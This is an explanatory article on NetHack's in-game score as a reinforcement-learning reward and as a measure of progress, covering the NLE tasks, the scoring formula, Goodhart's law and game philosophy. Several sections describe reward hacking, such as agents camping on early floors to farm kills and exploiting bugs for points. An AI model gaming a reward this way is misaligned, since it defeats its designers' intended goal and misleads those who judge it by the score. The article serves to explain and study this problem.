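# In-game score as a reward and a measure of progress for game-playing agents

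## What is a game score, and why are agents trained and judged on it?

In many games, players earn points under the game's rules, and their total is the in-game score. Artificial intelligence researchers train many of their agents (programs that observe a game and choose moves in it) to increase this score, and they rank the trained agents by it. Usually the researchers want something else, such as an agent that wins. The intended goal is whatever the designers of a game or an experiment want the player to achieve, and the score can rise without bringing the player any closer to it. For example, there is no dispute about what it means to win NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, but researchers have mostly trained and ranked their NetHack agents on points.

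### A game of NetHack

NetHack is a roguelike, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels in which death is permanent. The player picks a character, such as a valkyrie or a wizard, and moves it turn by turn across a map of text symbols. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) outline a full game in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*. The player starts on the top floor, fights down through more than fifty levels to Moloch's Sanctum at the bottom, takes the Amulet of Yendor from the High Priest of Moloch, and carries it back up. Leaving the dungeon with the Amulet leads to the Elemental Planes and then to the Astral Plane, where the player must find the high altar of the character's own god and offer the Amulet there. The god then grants the character immortality, which wins the game and is known to players as ascension.

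A lot can go wrong on the way. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Medusa's Island, which the character can reach only across water. The water rusts armour and wipes scrolls blank, and a kraken in it can drown the character. Greasing the armour stops the kraken from getting a grip, but if the can of grease is cursed, the character's hands become slippery and drop the weapon. On the island, one look at Medusa kills the character. A player who dies there starts again on the first floor of a different dungeon, where general lessons from the last game still apply but knowledge of its map does not.

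Expert wins usually take tens of thousands of turns, according to Küttler and colleagues, and an average winning game can run to hundreds of thousands. A turn is a unit of time inside the game, while a step is one action by the agent. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) points out that three key presses can make the character rest for 99 turns, while leafing through a menu uses steps but no game time.

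Computers have won NetHack, but for a long time they rarely did. By 2020, hand-written bots had ascended twice, both times on an older version of the game. According to Ryan and colleagues at the software-testing company Antithesis, one of those bots worked by predicting the game's random numbers. In September 2026, the language model GPT-6 Astra ascended on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Kenny (2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*) believes this was the first win by a language-model agent. Two months later, Ryan and colleagues reported that their search system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds (the numbers that fix a game's random events). Researchers began training agents on points before these results, when no learning agent came close to reaching the Amulet.

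### Reward, policy and discount factor

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. An agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, and training adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect more reward, which is a number the agent receives after each step. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot might get a positive number for placing the mug in the sink and a negative one for breaking it. As it tries different actions, training makes the ones that led to higher numbers more likely.

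Rewards arrive at different times, so the training procedure needs some way to weigh a small one now against a large one later. It uses a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the value of a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future. With discount factor $\gamma$ and reward $R_t$ at step $t$, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \gamma^3 R_3 + \dots$$

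Suppose an agent in a corridor can pick up a coin worth 1 right away or walk fifty steps to a door worth 100, but not both. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the door's reward is discounted to $100 \times 0.9^{50}$, about 0.5, so the best policy is to take the coin. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is discounted to about 60, so the best policy is to walk to the door.

In a long game, a discount factor very close to 1 helps distant rewards count, but raising it only works up to a point. When Matthews and colleagues trained a standard learning algorithm on NetHack, its results improved as they raised the discount factor to 0.9995 but collapsed above that, probably because estimates of total reward over so many steps become too noisy to learn from. Even at 0.9995, a reward 10,000 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value.

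### Training on a score and comparing by it

A game score has two separate uses. It can be the reward that an agent learns to accumulate, and researchers can use it to compare finished agents, regardless of how those agents were developed.

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) uses the game score only for comparison. It tests how well language models improve with experience while their weights stay frozen. Between rounds of NetHack, each model may revise its notes, tools and strategies, and then it plays ten new games. Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 in the first few rounds to about 6,000 in the last few, which is the evidence that it had learned something. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) instead uses the change in score as the training reward, but mainly measures how far the agent got in another way, because a higher score does not always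 mean progress towards a win.

It helps to keep the two jobs apart because a bad score does different damage in each. As a reward, it changes what the agent does. As a yardstick, it leaves the agent's play alone and gives people a wrong idea of which agent is better. (The line blurs when people build or select agents in order to top a ranking. The score then steers the agents' behaviour by way of their builders, even if no learning algorithm ever receives it as a reward.)

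### Why researchers do not simply reward winning

If the goal is ascension, the natural reward is 1 for ascending and 0 for everything else. This reward would be easy to program because, as Dharna and colleagues note, ascension is easy to detect. But ascension is so rare that the reward would carry no usable information.

In trial-and-error learning, some attempts earn more reward than others, and training shifts the agent's policy towards the better ones. An untrained agent playing NetHack moves more or less at random and dies on the first few floors. If only winning is rewarded, that game earns 0, and so does a much better game in which the character reaches level 20 before dying. When every attempt earns the same reward, training can't shift the policy towards the better ones. This problem is called sparse reward, meaning that an untrained agent receives reward so rarely that it learns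 almost nothing from it.

Agents can earn points early and often. The first kill on the first floor adds a few, so an agent that manages it does measurably better than one that doesn't. Points need no extra recording, since the game already keeps count, and they allow agents to be compared with people, who have played millions of games on public servers. Dharna and colleagues argue for game scores more generally, on the grounds that designers refine a game's feedback over years to lead human players to learn harder and harder skills, which are often the skills researchers want agents to learn. Training on the in-game score was already the convention for Atari games before anyone tried it at scale on NetHack.

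### The NetHack Learning Environment and its Score task

The NetHack Learning Environment (NLE), which Küttler and colleagues released in 2020, made NetHack a common research problem. It runs the ordinary game with unmodified rules (version 3.6.6 at release, 3.6.7 in the package that PyPI's *NetHack Learning Environment (NLE)* page describes), passes the state of the game to an agent and sends the agent's key presses back. It runs at around 14,000 steps a second on a laptop, so an agent can practise for a billion steps without enormous expense.

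The NLE came with seven tasks, each with its own reward.

| Task | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Staircase | 100 for reaching the stairs down |
| Pet | 100 for reaching the stairs down with the character's pet alongside |
| Eat | Each increase in nutrition |
| Gold | The amount of gold collected |
| Scout | 1 for each map square seen for the first time |
| Score | Each increase in the in-game score |
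| Oracle | 1,000 for reaching the Oracle, a landmark somewhere on levels five to nine |

All seven also subtract 0.001 for an action that uses no game time, such as walking into a wall.

The Score task turns a running total into a reward by taking differences. If the score is $S_t$ before an action and $S_{t+1}$ after it, the reward is

$$r_t = S_{t+1} - S_t.$$

An action that gains 20 points gives a reward of 20, and most actions give no reward. Leaving aside discounting and the small penalty, the rewards over a whole game add up to the final score minus the starting score, so an agent that maximizes its total reward also maximizes its final score.

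To keep training stable with rewards of very different sizes, Küttler and colleagues passed each one through the function $\tanh(r/100)$, which levels off near 1 for large gains. A gain of 50 points becomes about 0.46, and a gain of 1,000 becomes almost exactly 1. Twenty separate gains of 50 therefore count for roughly nine times as much in training as one gain of 1,000, although both add 1,000 points to the game score.

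Their baseline results show how a sparse reward can hinder learning. They trained agents for a billion steps per task. On the Oracle task, no agent found the Oracle except in one lucky valkyrie game, and the monk reached level 1.1 on average, so it hardly left the first floor. A monk with the same kind of neural network, trained on Score, averaged level 5.4. The agent rewarded for points was therefore already reaching the right depth, while the agent rewarded for finding the Oracle had learned nothing about getting there. A reward for ascension would be sparser still, because ascension is much further away than the Oracle. Frequent points don't guarantee learning either. The tourist trained on Score averaged 11 points and also stayed near the top until the researchers added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

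Küttler and colleagues' stated aim for the NLE was an agent that solves NetHack, which they defined as ten ascensions in a row with random characters in dungeons the agent had never seen. (GPT-6 Astra's single win as a valkyrie is well short of that.) They thought this was out of reach for machine learning for the foreseeable future, so they recommended comparing agents on the Score task in the meantime, by average score over 1,000 new games. They called the score "a sensible proxy for incremental progress" because it depends on things that go with progress: how deep the agent got, how many enemies it killed, how much gold it picked up and what it found out about potions, scrolls and wands.

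In the same passage they wrote that training agents to maximise the score is "likely insufficient for solving the game". They also knew that expert players can win while deliberately keeping their score low. Their case for using the score was therefore about early progress.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the intended goal. Meta AI's *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* (2020), the announcement that accompanied the software, describes all seven tasks as "only proxy tasks". Dharna and colleagues give two reasons why people train agents on proxies. The real goal may be too hard to write down, as with a suitably polite tone in conversation, or it may be clear but achieved too rarely to learn from. NetHack is an example of the second, and it is convenient to study because anyone can check whether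 an agent ascended, however it was trained, while politeness has no equally simple check.

The standard worry about proxies is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it is made a target. In NetHack, a high score is decent evidence of a strong game among people who are trying to win, since those who survive longer and go deeper pick up more points along the way. That link depends on how they play, and an agent trained to maximise score may play differently. If it finds a way to score more points without going deeper, training will favour that way, and a high score will no longer be much evidence of progress.

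Reward hacking means gaining high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Dharna and colleagues sort the cases by where the fault lies. In some, the reward itself is wrong, and the agent follows the rules but misses their point. In others, the reward is reasonable, but the agent exploits a bug or gap in the simulated world to skip the challenge. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, but the distinction matters for repairs because the first kind calls for a new reward and the second for a software fix. The best-known NetHack example is camping, which means staying on easy early levels to collect points instead of going deeper. Camping requires no bug, since the rules award points for each monster killed on the first floor.

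## How does NetHack award points, and how loosely are they tied to winning?

NetHack gives players points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper, plus small sums for things like finding out what a potion does. When the game ends, the program adds a few more points and, for most wins, doubles the total. The chapter *Scoring* in an older copy of the game's manual similarly describes the score as based on experience, loot, depth and how the game ended. The amounts are so uneven that a player can win with hardly any points, or earn many points without getting anywhere near the Amulet.

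### Points during play

For each kill, the player gets four times the monster's experience value, which depends mostly on the monster's level. According to NetHackWiki's *Source:NetHack 3.4.3/src/exper.c*, this value is 1 plus the square of the monster's level, plus bonuses for speed, good armour and dangerous attacks, and another 50 if the monster is above level 8. A jackal is level 0 and earns no bonuses, so its experience value is 1 and killing it brings 4 points. A level-10 monster has an experience value of at least 151, so killing it brings at least 604 points.

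NetHackWiki's *Score* lists the smaller awards. Players get 10 points for identifying a kind of wand, potion or scroll by using it, 80 for reading their first novel and 9 for silencing a squeaky floorboard. A foul-tasting drink from a sink earns 4 points, the same as killing a jackal. The Oracle, which agents failed to find in the NLE's Oracle task, sells minor and major consultations, and the first of each kind earns points. A major consultation bought before a minor one earns $210 + 21L$ points, where $L$ is the character's experience level.

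Each gold piece beyond the character's starting amount adds 1 point. Depth adds 50 points for every level below the first, and another 1,000 for every level beyond the twentieth, up to 10,000. If $E$ stands for the points from kills and small awards, $G$ for the gold gained and $D$ for the deepest level reached, the running score is

$$S = E + G + 50(D-1) + 1000\min(10, \max(0, D-20)).$$

NetHack awards points for depth unevenly. Each new level down to the twentieth earns 50 points, about as much as killing a dozen jackals. Each of the next ten earns 1,050. After level 30 the rate drops back to 50, although the character must still reach Moloch's Sanctum, where the Amulet is, somewhere between levels 45 and 53. The descent from level 30 to the Sanctum adds only 750 to 1,150 points for depth, roughly as much as one level in the twenties.

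Climbing back up earns no points for depth, because the formula uses the deepest level reached. NetHackWiki lists no points for picking up the Amulet either. A character can therefore finish the hardest part of the game, from the Sanctum onwards, without its running score changing, unless it kills something or picks up gold.

### What the game adds at the end

NetHack's *end.c* (2019), the source file that handles the end of a game in version 3.6.6, contains the rest of the formula. If the character died, the program first subtracts a tenth of the gold gained. The manual gives an in-story reason, which is that the guild hears about only 90% of the gold when someone finds the corpse. If the character ascended, the program may then multiply the total.

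The score multiplier for ascending depends on alignment. Every character starts out lawful, neutral or chaotic and serves a god of that alignment. A player who stays loyal to that god and ascends gets double the score. One who converts permanently, but puts on a magic helmet to switch back before offering the Amulet, gets one and a half times the score. A player who ascends under an alignment other than the original still wins, but gets no multiplier.

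After this, the program adds the value of treasure, provided the character ascended or left the dungeon alive. Gems and amulets count at their listed price, artifacts (unique magical items) at two and a half times theirs, and each pet standing next to the character adds its remaining hit points. The complete formula is

$$F = m\left[E + gG + 50(D-1) + 1000\min(10, \max(0, D-20))\right] + T,$$

where $m$ is the multiplier (2, 1.5 or 1), $g$ is 0.9 for a character who died and 1 otherwise, and $T$ is the value of treasure and pets.

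Suppose a loyal character has killed monsters with a combined experience value of 100,000, identified 30 items by using them, gained 2,000 gold and found the Sanctum on level 50. The kills are worth 400,000 points, the items 300, the gold 2,000 and the depth 12,450, for a running score of 414,750, of which depth makes up 3%. Ascending doubles the running score to 829,500. A diamond then adds 4,000 and an artifact priced at 2,000 adds 5,000, for a final score of 838,500.

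These rules have changed little. *Calculation of player's score in NetHack 3.4* (O'Donnell, 2003) gives the same values for kills, items, the Oracle, gold and depth. The main change was to the multiplier, which doubled the score for every ascension in versions 3.0.0 to 3.4.3 and gained its alignment conditions in 3.6.0, according to NetHackWiki's *Ascension*. NetHack 5.0.0, released in May 2026, has more than 3,100 fixes and changes, but the short announcement, LWN's *NetHack 5.0.0 released* (2026), mentions none that affects scoring. The NLE runs version 3.6, so its results depend on that version's rules whatever changed in 5.0.0.

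### The lowest winning score

To win with as few points as possible, a player kills nothing, identifies nothing by using it and never consults the Oracle. Before offering the Amulet, the player drops all gold and treasure and keeps any pets at a distance. Only the points for depth remain, and these are lowest when the Sanctum lies on level 45:

$$50 \times 44 + 10{,}000 = 12{,}200.$$

Under the old rule, the program doubled this to 24,400. Players worked out the minimum winning score themselves. HanClinto (2007), in *Theta's Devnull Low Scoring Ascension*, initially calculated it as 24,900, believing that the Sanctum is never above level 50, and another player in the discussion corrected the level to 45. A player had already won with 24,440 points in 2004, and NetHackWiki records a win at exactly 24,400 in a 2014 tournament.

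*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) instead gives a minimum winning score of 12,200 points, which is the sum before doubling. The paper reports on a competition for programs that play NetHack through the NLE. Its figure is correct for version 3.6.6, which the competition used, because a player can now avoid the doubling by ascending under a changed alignment. A character that keeps its original alignment still can't win with fewer than 24,400 points.

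Killing a jackal earns 4 points, so killing 3,050 of them earns as many points as the lowest possible win, and killing 6,100 earns as many as the lowest win by a loyal character. A player could in principle do this without leaving the first floor.

### Average and record wins

Most winners score far more than the minimum. In a sample of 20,000 games won by people on the public server alt.org, Hambro and colleagues found an average of 6.98 million points, about 570 times the minimum. Even with the Sanctum at level 53 and the full doubling, depth adds 25,200 points, less than 0.4% of the average.

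The average is a poor guide to the score of a typical win here, because a few enormous scores can raise it. Many older copies of NetHack stored the score as a 32-bit number, which can't go above 2,147,483,647. If just 65 of the 20,000 games had ended at that limit and the rest had scored nothing, the average would have been about 6.98 million. There is no reason to think the sample looked like that, but the median would have been more informative.

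Hambro and colleagues use the gap between 12,200 and 6.98 million as evidence that a high score generally goes with good play, though they also say that the score doesn't directly track progress towards ascension. The gap shows that people who win usually collect a lot of points along the way, but not that a player with a lot of points is close to winning. Testing that requires scores from lost games. In the competition, about one in twenty of the best bot's games as a valkyrie passed 30,000 points, more than a loyal character needs to win, yet no bot came close to ascending.

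The highest possible score is the largest number the computer can store. On a 64-bit machine this is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, and NetHackWiki records a win with exactly that score in the Junethack tournament. Such scores are possible because of a bug that creates too much gold when a statue with gold inside it comes to life. A player can repeat this to get a practically unlimited supply.

Before the developers added a safeguard, a score that went over the limit could wrap around and become negative. NetHackWiki's *Integer overflow* lists two such games on the public server, one from 2006 with a score of −2,147,474,899 and one from 2007 with −2,145,868,906. If the first total wrapped around once, its true value was 2,147,492,397, only 8,750 points over the limit. Anyone ranking players by the recorded number would have put two gigantic scores at the very bottom. The current code checks whether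 an addition has produced a negative result and, if so, sets the score to the maximum. (Even this is not quite safe, because the C language doesn't define what happens when a signed number overflows.)

### Which points can run out

The rules limit the points a player can get from some sources but not from others. In the table, the limit for depth assumes the deepest possible Sanctum, and the limit for the Oracle assumes a character at level 30, the highest experience level, who buys the major consultation first.

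| Source of points | Most it can add to the running score |
|---|---|
| 50 per level of depth | 2,600 |
| 1,000 per level beyond the twentieth | 10,000 |
| Oracle consultations | 849 |
| First novel | 80 |
| Identifying items by using them | 10 for each kind of wand, potion or scroll |
| Killing monsters | No limit |
| Collecting gold | No limit |

Kills matter most because a player can keep earning points from them without leaving the first level. New monsters keep appearing on every level, and the thousandth jackal is worth as many points as the first. Even in ordinary play, fighting supplies most of the score, according to the team that built the best neural-network entry in the 2021 competition. Points for depth, by contrast, stop at 12,600, and a player can earn them only by going where the character is more likely to die.

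Some players and bots bred monsters to kill. The bot BotHack bred black puddings and killed them in large numbers, mainly to strengthen its character and get items. The developers stopped this in versions after 3.6.0, but ordinary monsters still appear for as long as the game lasts.

Hunger and bad luck end most games long before scores become enormous, but the rules allow very long games. Versions up to 3.6.7 have no turn limit and don't protect the turn counter against overflow. The developers planned a limit of one billion turns for version 3.7, about 27,000 times the length of GPT-6 Astra's winning game.

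### Why winning adds almost nothing to the NLE's reward

The NLE's Score task turns the running score, which normally appears in the status lines at the bottom of the screen, into reward. An agent's rewards therefore add up to the last running score, without the final adjustments.

The running score has no term for winning. In NetHack's *botl.c* (1996), a source file from an earlier version, the function that computes the score adds only the gold gained, the points earned and the two depth bonuses. The ending code in version 3.6.6 is consistent with this. When a game ends, the program updates the status lines for the last time before calculating the ascension multiplier, so the doubled score can't appear there.

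Offering the Amulet to the right god therefore adds almost nothing to the agent's reward. If the character with a running score of 414,750 ascends, its final score is 838,500. If it dies one step before the offering, its final score is 414,550, because it loses a tenth of its gold. An agent trained on the running score would collect practically the same reward in both games, even though one final score is about twice the other. Winning also cuts off any further points, just as dying does.

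EnvCommons' *NetHack*, a newer agent environment built on the NLE, also rewards the agent with the raw change in score after every keystroke, for up to a million keystrokes. The game ends if the character ascends, but the reward description lists no bonus for ascending.

Adding the doubling to the reward would fix this for EnvCommons, where the example character would receive another 414,750 points for winning. It would have helped the NLE's original baseline agents much less, because their training kept every reward below 1. A win worth hundreds of thousands of points would have earned them about the same reward as killing one level-10 monster.

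This problem affects agents that can get the Amulet to the altar. It didn't hold back the agents of 2020, which died far too early for the ascension bonus to matter. Hambro and colleagues ranked agents by number of ascensions and used points only to break ties, but a ranking rule doesn't change the reward an agent receives while it trains.

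## When is scoring the point of the game, and when is it not?

Whether a game's score is a good proxy depends on the goal. In NetHack, the score shows exactly how well a player is doing if they want as many points as possible, but it is a poor guide if they want to ascend. The game's rules often set the goal by defining what counts as winning, but players sometimes choose a different one, and researchers can choose their own for an experiment.

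### When points are the goal

In the classic form of Tetris, blocks fall faster and faster until the stack reaches the top of the screen. Every game ends in a loss, so what matters is how many points the player scores first. Many early arcade games also have no ending for the player to reach. In *Games and the art of agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives an example without a computer: two people try to keep a tennis ball in play for as long as they can. They will miss eventually, so they can only aim for a long rally.

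In golf, too, the count is part of the goal. The philosopher Bernard Suits (1967) points out in *What Is a Game?* that golfers are trying to get a ball into the holes with the fewest strokes of a club. If they only wanted the ball in the holes, they could put it there by hand.

For games like these, the score is the right reward. Training can still go wrong, for instance if the agent finds a bug that lets it collect free points, but scoring is clearly what the agent should be trying to do.

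### When points only decide who wins

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the one with more points at the end wins, regardless of the margin. White gets a bonus for moving second, typically 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties.

In May 2017, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point in the first of three games. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis explained afterwards that AlphaGo tries to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the size of its lead, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017). DeepMind had trained earlier versions for the same goal. The program played against itself, and training adjusted its policy according to who won. A second network learned to predict the winner from a position.

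The two aims can call for different moves. Suppose a program is ahead and has to choose between a safe move and a bold one. After the safe move it wins 99% of the time by half a point, and otherwise loses by half a point. After the bold move it wins 90% of the time by 20.5 points, and otherwise loses by 5.5. The average lead is

$$0.99 \times 0.5 - 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.49$$

for the safe move and

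$$0.9 \times 20.5 - 0.1 \times 5.5 = 17.9$$

for the bold one. A program that maximises its lead would choose the bold move and lose ten times as often.

The margin would also have been a poor measure for AlphaGo. Okun, who reported from the event, described AlphaGo as having let Ke Jie get within half a point, which makes the game look close. This style of play makes such programs harder to learn from. Once ahead, they often give points away, so their moves aren't always the best ones on the board.

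DeepMind could reward only winning in Go because the game has two sides. When a program plays itself, one side wins every game, even if both play terribly, so training always has some wins to learn from. NetHack has a single player, and a beginner can lose every game for years, so a program rewarded only for winning may have no wins to learn from.

### When points sit beside another goal

NetHack has points and a separate way to win. So do some racing games, such as CoastRunners, where the aim is to finish the race but players earn points for hitting targets along the course. In these games, whether more points mean more progress depends on which actions earn points.

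Even closely related games can score differently. Rogue, the game from around 1980 that gave roguelikes their name, also sends the player down a dungeon for the Amulet of Yendor, but its score is gold. According to *score.c* (2011), a source file from the version of Rogue that comes with the NetBSD operating system, characters who die lose a tenth of their gold, while those who quit keep all of it. Characters who win sell everything in their pack except food, and the proceeds, including 5,000 for the Amulet, count towards the score.

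Killing a monster doesn't by itself add to Rogue's score, but winning does so directly. A higher score still doesn't always mean a win, because the high-score table ranks characters by gold, and one who died with more gold can rank above one who won with less. The table does label the winner "a total winner". Training an agent on Rogue's score would pose a different problem from training one on NetHack's, although the two games look similar and have almost the same quest.

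### How NetHack players treat their points

Many experienced NetHack players admire a low score. NetHackWiki calls wins with few points "generally more prestigious", because the player won with less effort. In practice, such a win takes a lot of care. Without kills, the character usually gains experience levels by drinking potions or eating a wraith corpse. Patient players also find out what an unknown wand does by waiting for a monster to use it, which earns them no points.

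In 2007 a player called theta won a tournament game with 25,360 points, and HanClinto and other players worked backwards from the total to guess where the points came from. The score before doubling was 12,680. The tournament's log gives the deepest level as 49, which accounts for 12,400 of those points. That leaves at most 280 for everything else in a game of 39,701 turns, the equivalent of killing 70 jackals.

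Winning with the minimum score is one of many conducts, which are restrictions that players choose to play under. The game tracks some of them, such as eating no meat, eating nothing or killing no monsters. Players have added others. NetHackWiki's *Unofficial conduct* describes extinctionists, who kill every monster until no more appear, which is nearly the opposite of playing for the minimum score.

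When Studebaker, in *highest scoring nethack game*, asked other players about a game with an enormous score, two replied that conducts, which don't earn points, should. Another called the score "broken" because several games had ended on exactly the largest number the counter could hold, and would rather have tried for a win with zero points. Players who did want a huge score were advised to keep killing one of the Riders, monsters that come back to life and guard the game's last level, the Astral Plane. A player who did this would be close to the winning altar but putting off the win to collect more points.

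Tournaments often give awards for both the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring ascension, so even the high-score award goes to somebody who won. Hardfought's *General Rules* for the November NetHack Tournament give bonus points for winning under a conduct, calculated as multiples of a base of 50. One trophy is for winning without a particular kind of monster dying, and the player loses it even if a pet kills one. Players can also form clans to pursue trophies that require several wins and would be hard to earn alone, according to Hardfought's *The November Nethack Tournament*.

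The Z-score is a more direct replacement for points. It exists because players don't consider the in-game score a reliable measure of ability, as NetHackWiki's *Z-score* explains. A player's first win with a role, such as wizard or priest, is worth 1. The second win with the same role is worth 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, so that $n$ wins with one role give

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}.$$

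If a player's nth win with a role adds 1/n to their score, four wins as a wizard and one as a priest give 3.08, while five wins with five different roles give 5. NetHack has thirteen roles, so a player who wins once with each gets 13. Reaching 13 as a wizard alone would take about 248,000 wins.

The Z-score has limits too. It ignores lost games, so a player who wins five games out of five ranks the same as one who wins five out of five hundred. Wins can be used to rank players because enough of them win, but the learning agents of 2020 would all have had a Z-score of 0, so it could not have been used to compare them. GPT-6 Astra's win as a valkyrie would give it a Z-score of 1.

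### The record that SWAGGINZZZ's makers gave up

Some players compete on speed. According to NetHackWiki's *Speed ascension*, most people's first win takes 50,000 to 100,000 turns, and anything under 20,000 probably counts as fast. SWAGGINZZZ, the early bot that predicted the game's random numbers, won in 2,087 turns. The game lasted 7 minutes and 15 seconds, and a person spent the first six minutes looking for a suitable fountain.

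The random numbers depended on one of about 4.3 billion possible seeds. The bot's makers used a great deal of computing power to build a table of around 100 gigabytes that matched a character's starting items to the seed. They chose a tourist because tourists start with many random items. Once the bot knew the seed, it could play ahead on its own copy of the game and retry each stage until it worked. If the coming random numbers were bad, the character walked into a wall, which used up a random number but no game time.

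The makers wanted a single game to hold three records on the public server alt.org, for fewest turns, shortest time and highest score. They got the first two. pellsson, in *SWAGGINZZZ*, writes that a high enough score "would not have been terribly difficult", because the bot could get unlimited wishes from the fountain. The bot would have needed about 2,000 more wishes, each for a stack of four or five dilithium crystals, the most valuable gems in the game. The makers dropped the idea because they thought so much extra input would waste the server's resources.

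They had set out to get a high score, but with unlimited wishes, that meant repeating one trick 2,000 times. For pellsson, the extremely complicated part was getting the character safely through the game, even with the random numbers known in advance.

### What Suits and Nguyen say about goals

Suits's theory of games helps to explain how one program can support so many different contests. In *The Elements of Sport*, Suits (1973) defines playing a game, in short, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A runner in a race has three goals. The first is to cross the line ahead of the others, which a runner could also do by cutting across the infield. Suits calls this the pre-lusory goal, from the Latin word for game, because it can be described without mentioning the rules. The second is to win, which means crossing first by permitted means. The third is to take part in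 a race at all, which is a goal in the runner's life outside the game.

In NetHack, the obvious pre-lusory goal is to get the Amulet onto the right altar. A player who did this by editing a saved game would reach the goal without winning. Whether SWAGGINZZZ won is less clear. It sent the server ordinary key presses, but it had first tested what would happen, and pellsson expects some people to call that cheating. By Suits's definition, it won only if the rules that players accept on the server allow such help.

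Suits also thought that any achievable state of affairs could, with enough ingenuity, become the goal of a game. In NetHack, that goal could be a score of 24,400 at the moment of ascension, or the largest score the counter will hold. Players with these two goals are playing different games with the same software, and neither group has misunderstood NetHack.

The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the "Lusory Attitude"* (2026) recounts how Suits distinguished triflers, who follow a game's rules but ignore its goal, from cheats, who care about the goal but not the rules. An agent that kills jackals on the first floor behaves like a trifler if the goal is ascension. But the word fits the agent less well than it fits a person, because researchers chose the agent's reward and it never had the chance to take up the goal of ascending.

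Nguyen builds on Suits by separating two reasons for trying to win. In achievement play, a person wants the win itself or something that comes with it, such as prize money. In striving play, a person temporarily adopts the goal of winning to enjoy the struggle. For example, Nguyen played racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment. He tried hard to win during a game, but it would have made sense for him to turn down free lessons, because they would have made him too good and spoiled the match.

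A striving player still has to mean it while the game lasts. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly and kept handing him money so that he could bankrupt him again. The boy had lost hold of the idea that one plays to finish the job. (The advice about killing a Rider over and over would have a player do something similar, although there the reason for delay is points.)

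Scores matter to both kinds of player because they make it clear what to try for. In his later book *The Score*, Nguyen (2026) asks why scoring systems are so enjoyable in games and so deadening in work and education. Part of his answer is that players are free to stop pursuing a game's score and choose another goal. As a rock climber, he first pursued harder and harder grades, which improved his climbing. When this became tedious, he switched to climbing moderate routes gracefully. NetHack players do the same when they turn from high scores to conducts.

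Institutional measures are harder to set aside than a game's points. Nguyen calls it value capture when a simple, usually numerical version of someone's values replaces the values themselves, as when a student stops caring about education and starts caring about grades. Institutional measures can also be wrong in a way that a game's points can't. Green tokens can decide the winner of a board game just because the rules make them count, but a university ranking is supposed to measure something that exists apart from the ranking, and may measure it badly.

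This part of Nguyen's argument is the most useful for NetHack. The 4 points for killing a jackal can't be a mistake as a rule of the game, but they may well be too many when researchers use the score to measure progress towards ascension. Nguyen describes a similar choice by a team that wanted to build an AI to make good art and trained it on the hours people spent watching Netflix shows. When he objected that this would produce addictive shows, the team answered that it was the data they had.

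Nguyen doesn't reject measurement altogether. In an interview for 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he describes how New York's police introduced counts of arrests and closed cases. At first the counts exposed corruption and bias, but officers later learned to improve them by discouraging people from reporting crimes. Nguyen admits that he got this story from the television series *The Wire*, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. It fits Küttler and colleagues' argument that NetHack's score would be useful early on.

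### Is whatever a game counts its goal?

One could object that this is too complicated, and that a player with more points has played better, regardless of what anyone else wanted, because the designers decided what to count. In *What is a game?*, the blogger archimedeanmonoid distinguishes people who define a game by its rules and goals from people who define it by how players behave. The first group might well say that low-score wins and conducts are just players' habits, and that we learn nothing about NetHack itself from them.

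The game's own manual gives some support for this. *Scoring* advises players in a dangerous fight to consider quitting so that they don't lose gold by dying, but quitting also ends their chance to ascend in that game. NetHack also keeps a list of top scores and doubles the score for most wins, so its designers evidently meant the score to at least partly reflect how well a game went.

The view that scoring is the point of the game fits Tetris better than Go, where AlphaGo gave up points and still achieved its goal of winning. A Go player does need more points than the opponent, but only because the rules define winning that way, and we couldn't have learned that just by counting points.

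Besides points, NetHack keeps track of turns, gold, the deepest level reached and which conducts the player has kept. These can't all be goals to maximise, since a player who keeps the pacifist conduct by killing nothing gives up the largest source of points. Being counted is therefore not enough to make something the goal, and the game treats ascension as the successful end of the quest, however low the score.

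Points are a good goal for anyone who chooses them, including researchers. Küttler and colleagues wanted ascensions, so they were using the score as a proxy. A researcher who had wanted points all along would have no reason to object to an agent that stayed on the first floor and killed jackals.

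## Why can a player that maximises the score fail to win?

A player that maximises its score will still win if winning is the best way to get points. In NetHack it may not be, because a patient player can collect points in relative safety for a very long time. A small model with invented numbers shows how this works.

### A choice between camping and winning

Suppose an agent camps on the first floor. It earns 0.2 points a step on average, the equivalent of one jackal every twenty steps, and on each step it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. It lasts 10,000 steps on average, so it can expect

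$$0.2 \times 10{,}000 = 2{,}000 \text{ points}.$$

It could go for the Amulet instead. Suppose the attempt pays 24,400 points, the lowest score for a loyal win, with chance $q$, and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected value is $24{,}400q$, which beats camping if

$$q > \frac{2{,}000}{24{,}400} \approx 8.2\%.$$

If the camper becomes ten times safer, so that its chance of dying is 1 in 100,000 per step, camping is worth 20,000 points and the attempt is worth making only if $q$ exceeds about 82%. An agent that would win half its attempts should now keep camping, although it should have made the attempt at the earlier death rate. If the camper becomes ten times safer again, camping is worth 200,000 points and even a certain win would score less than camping.

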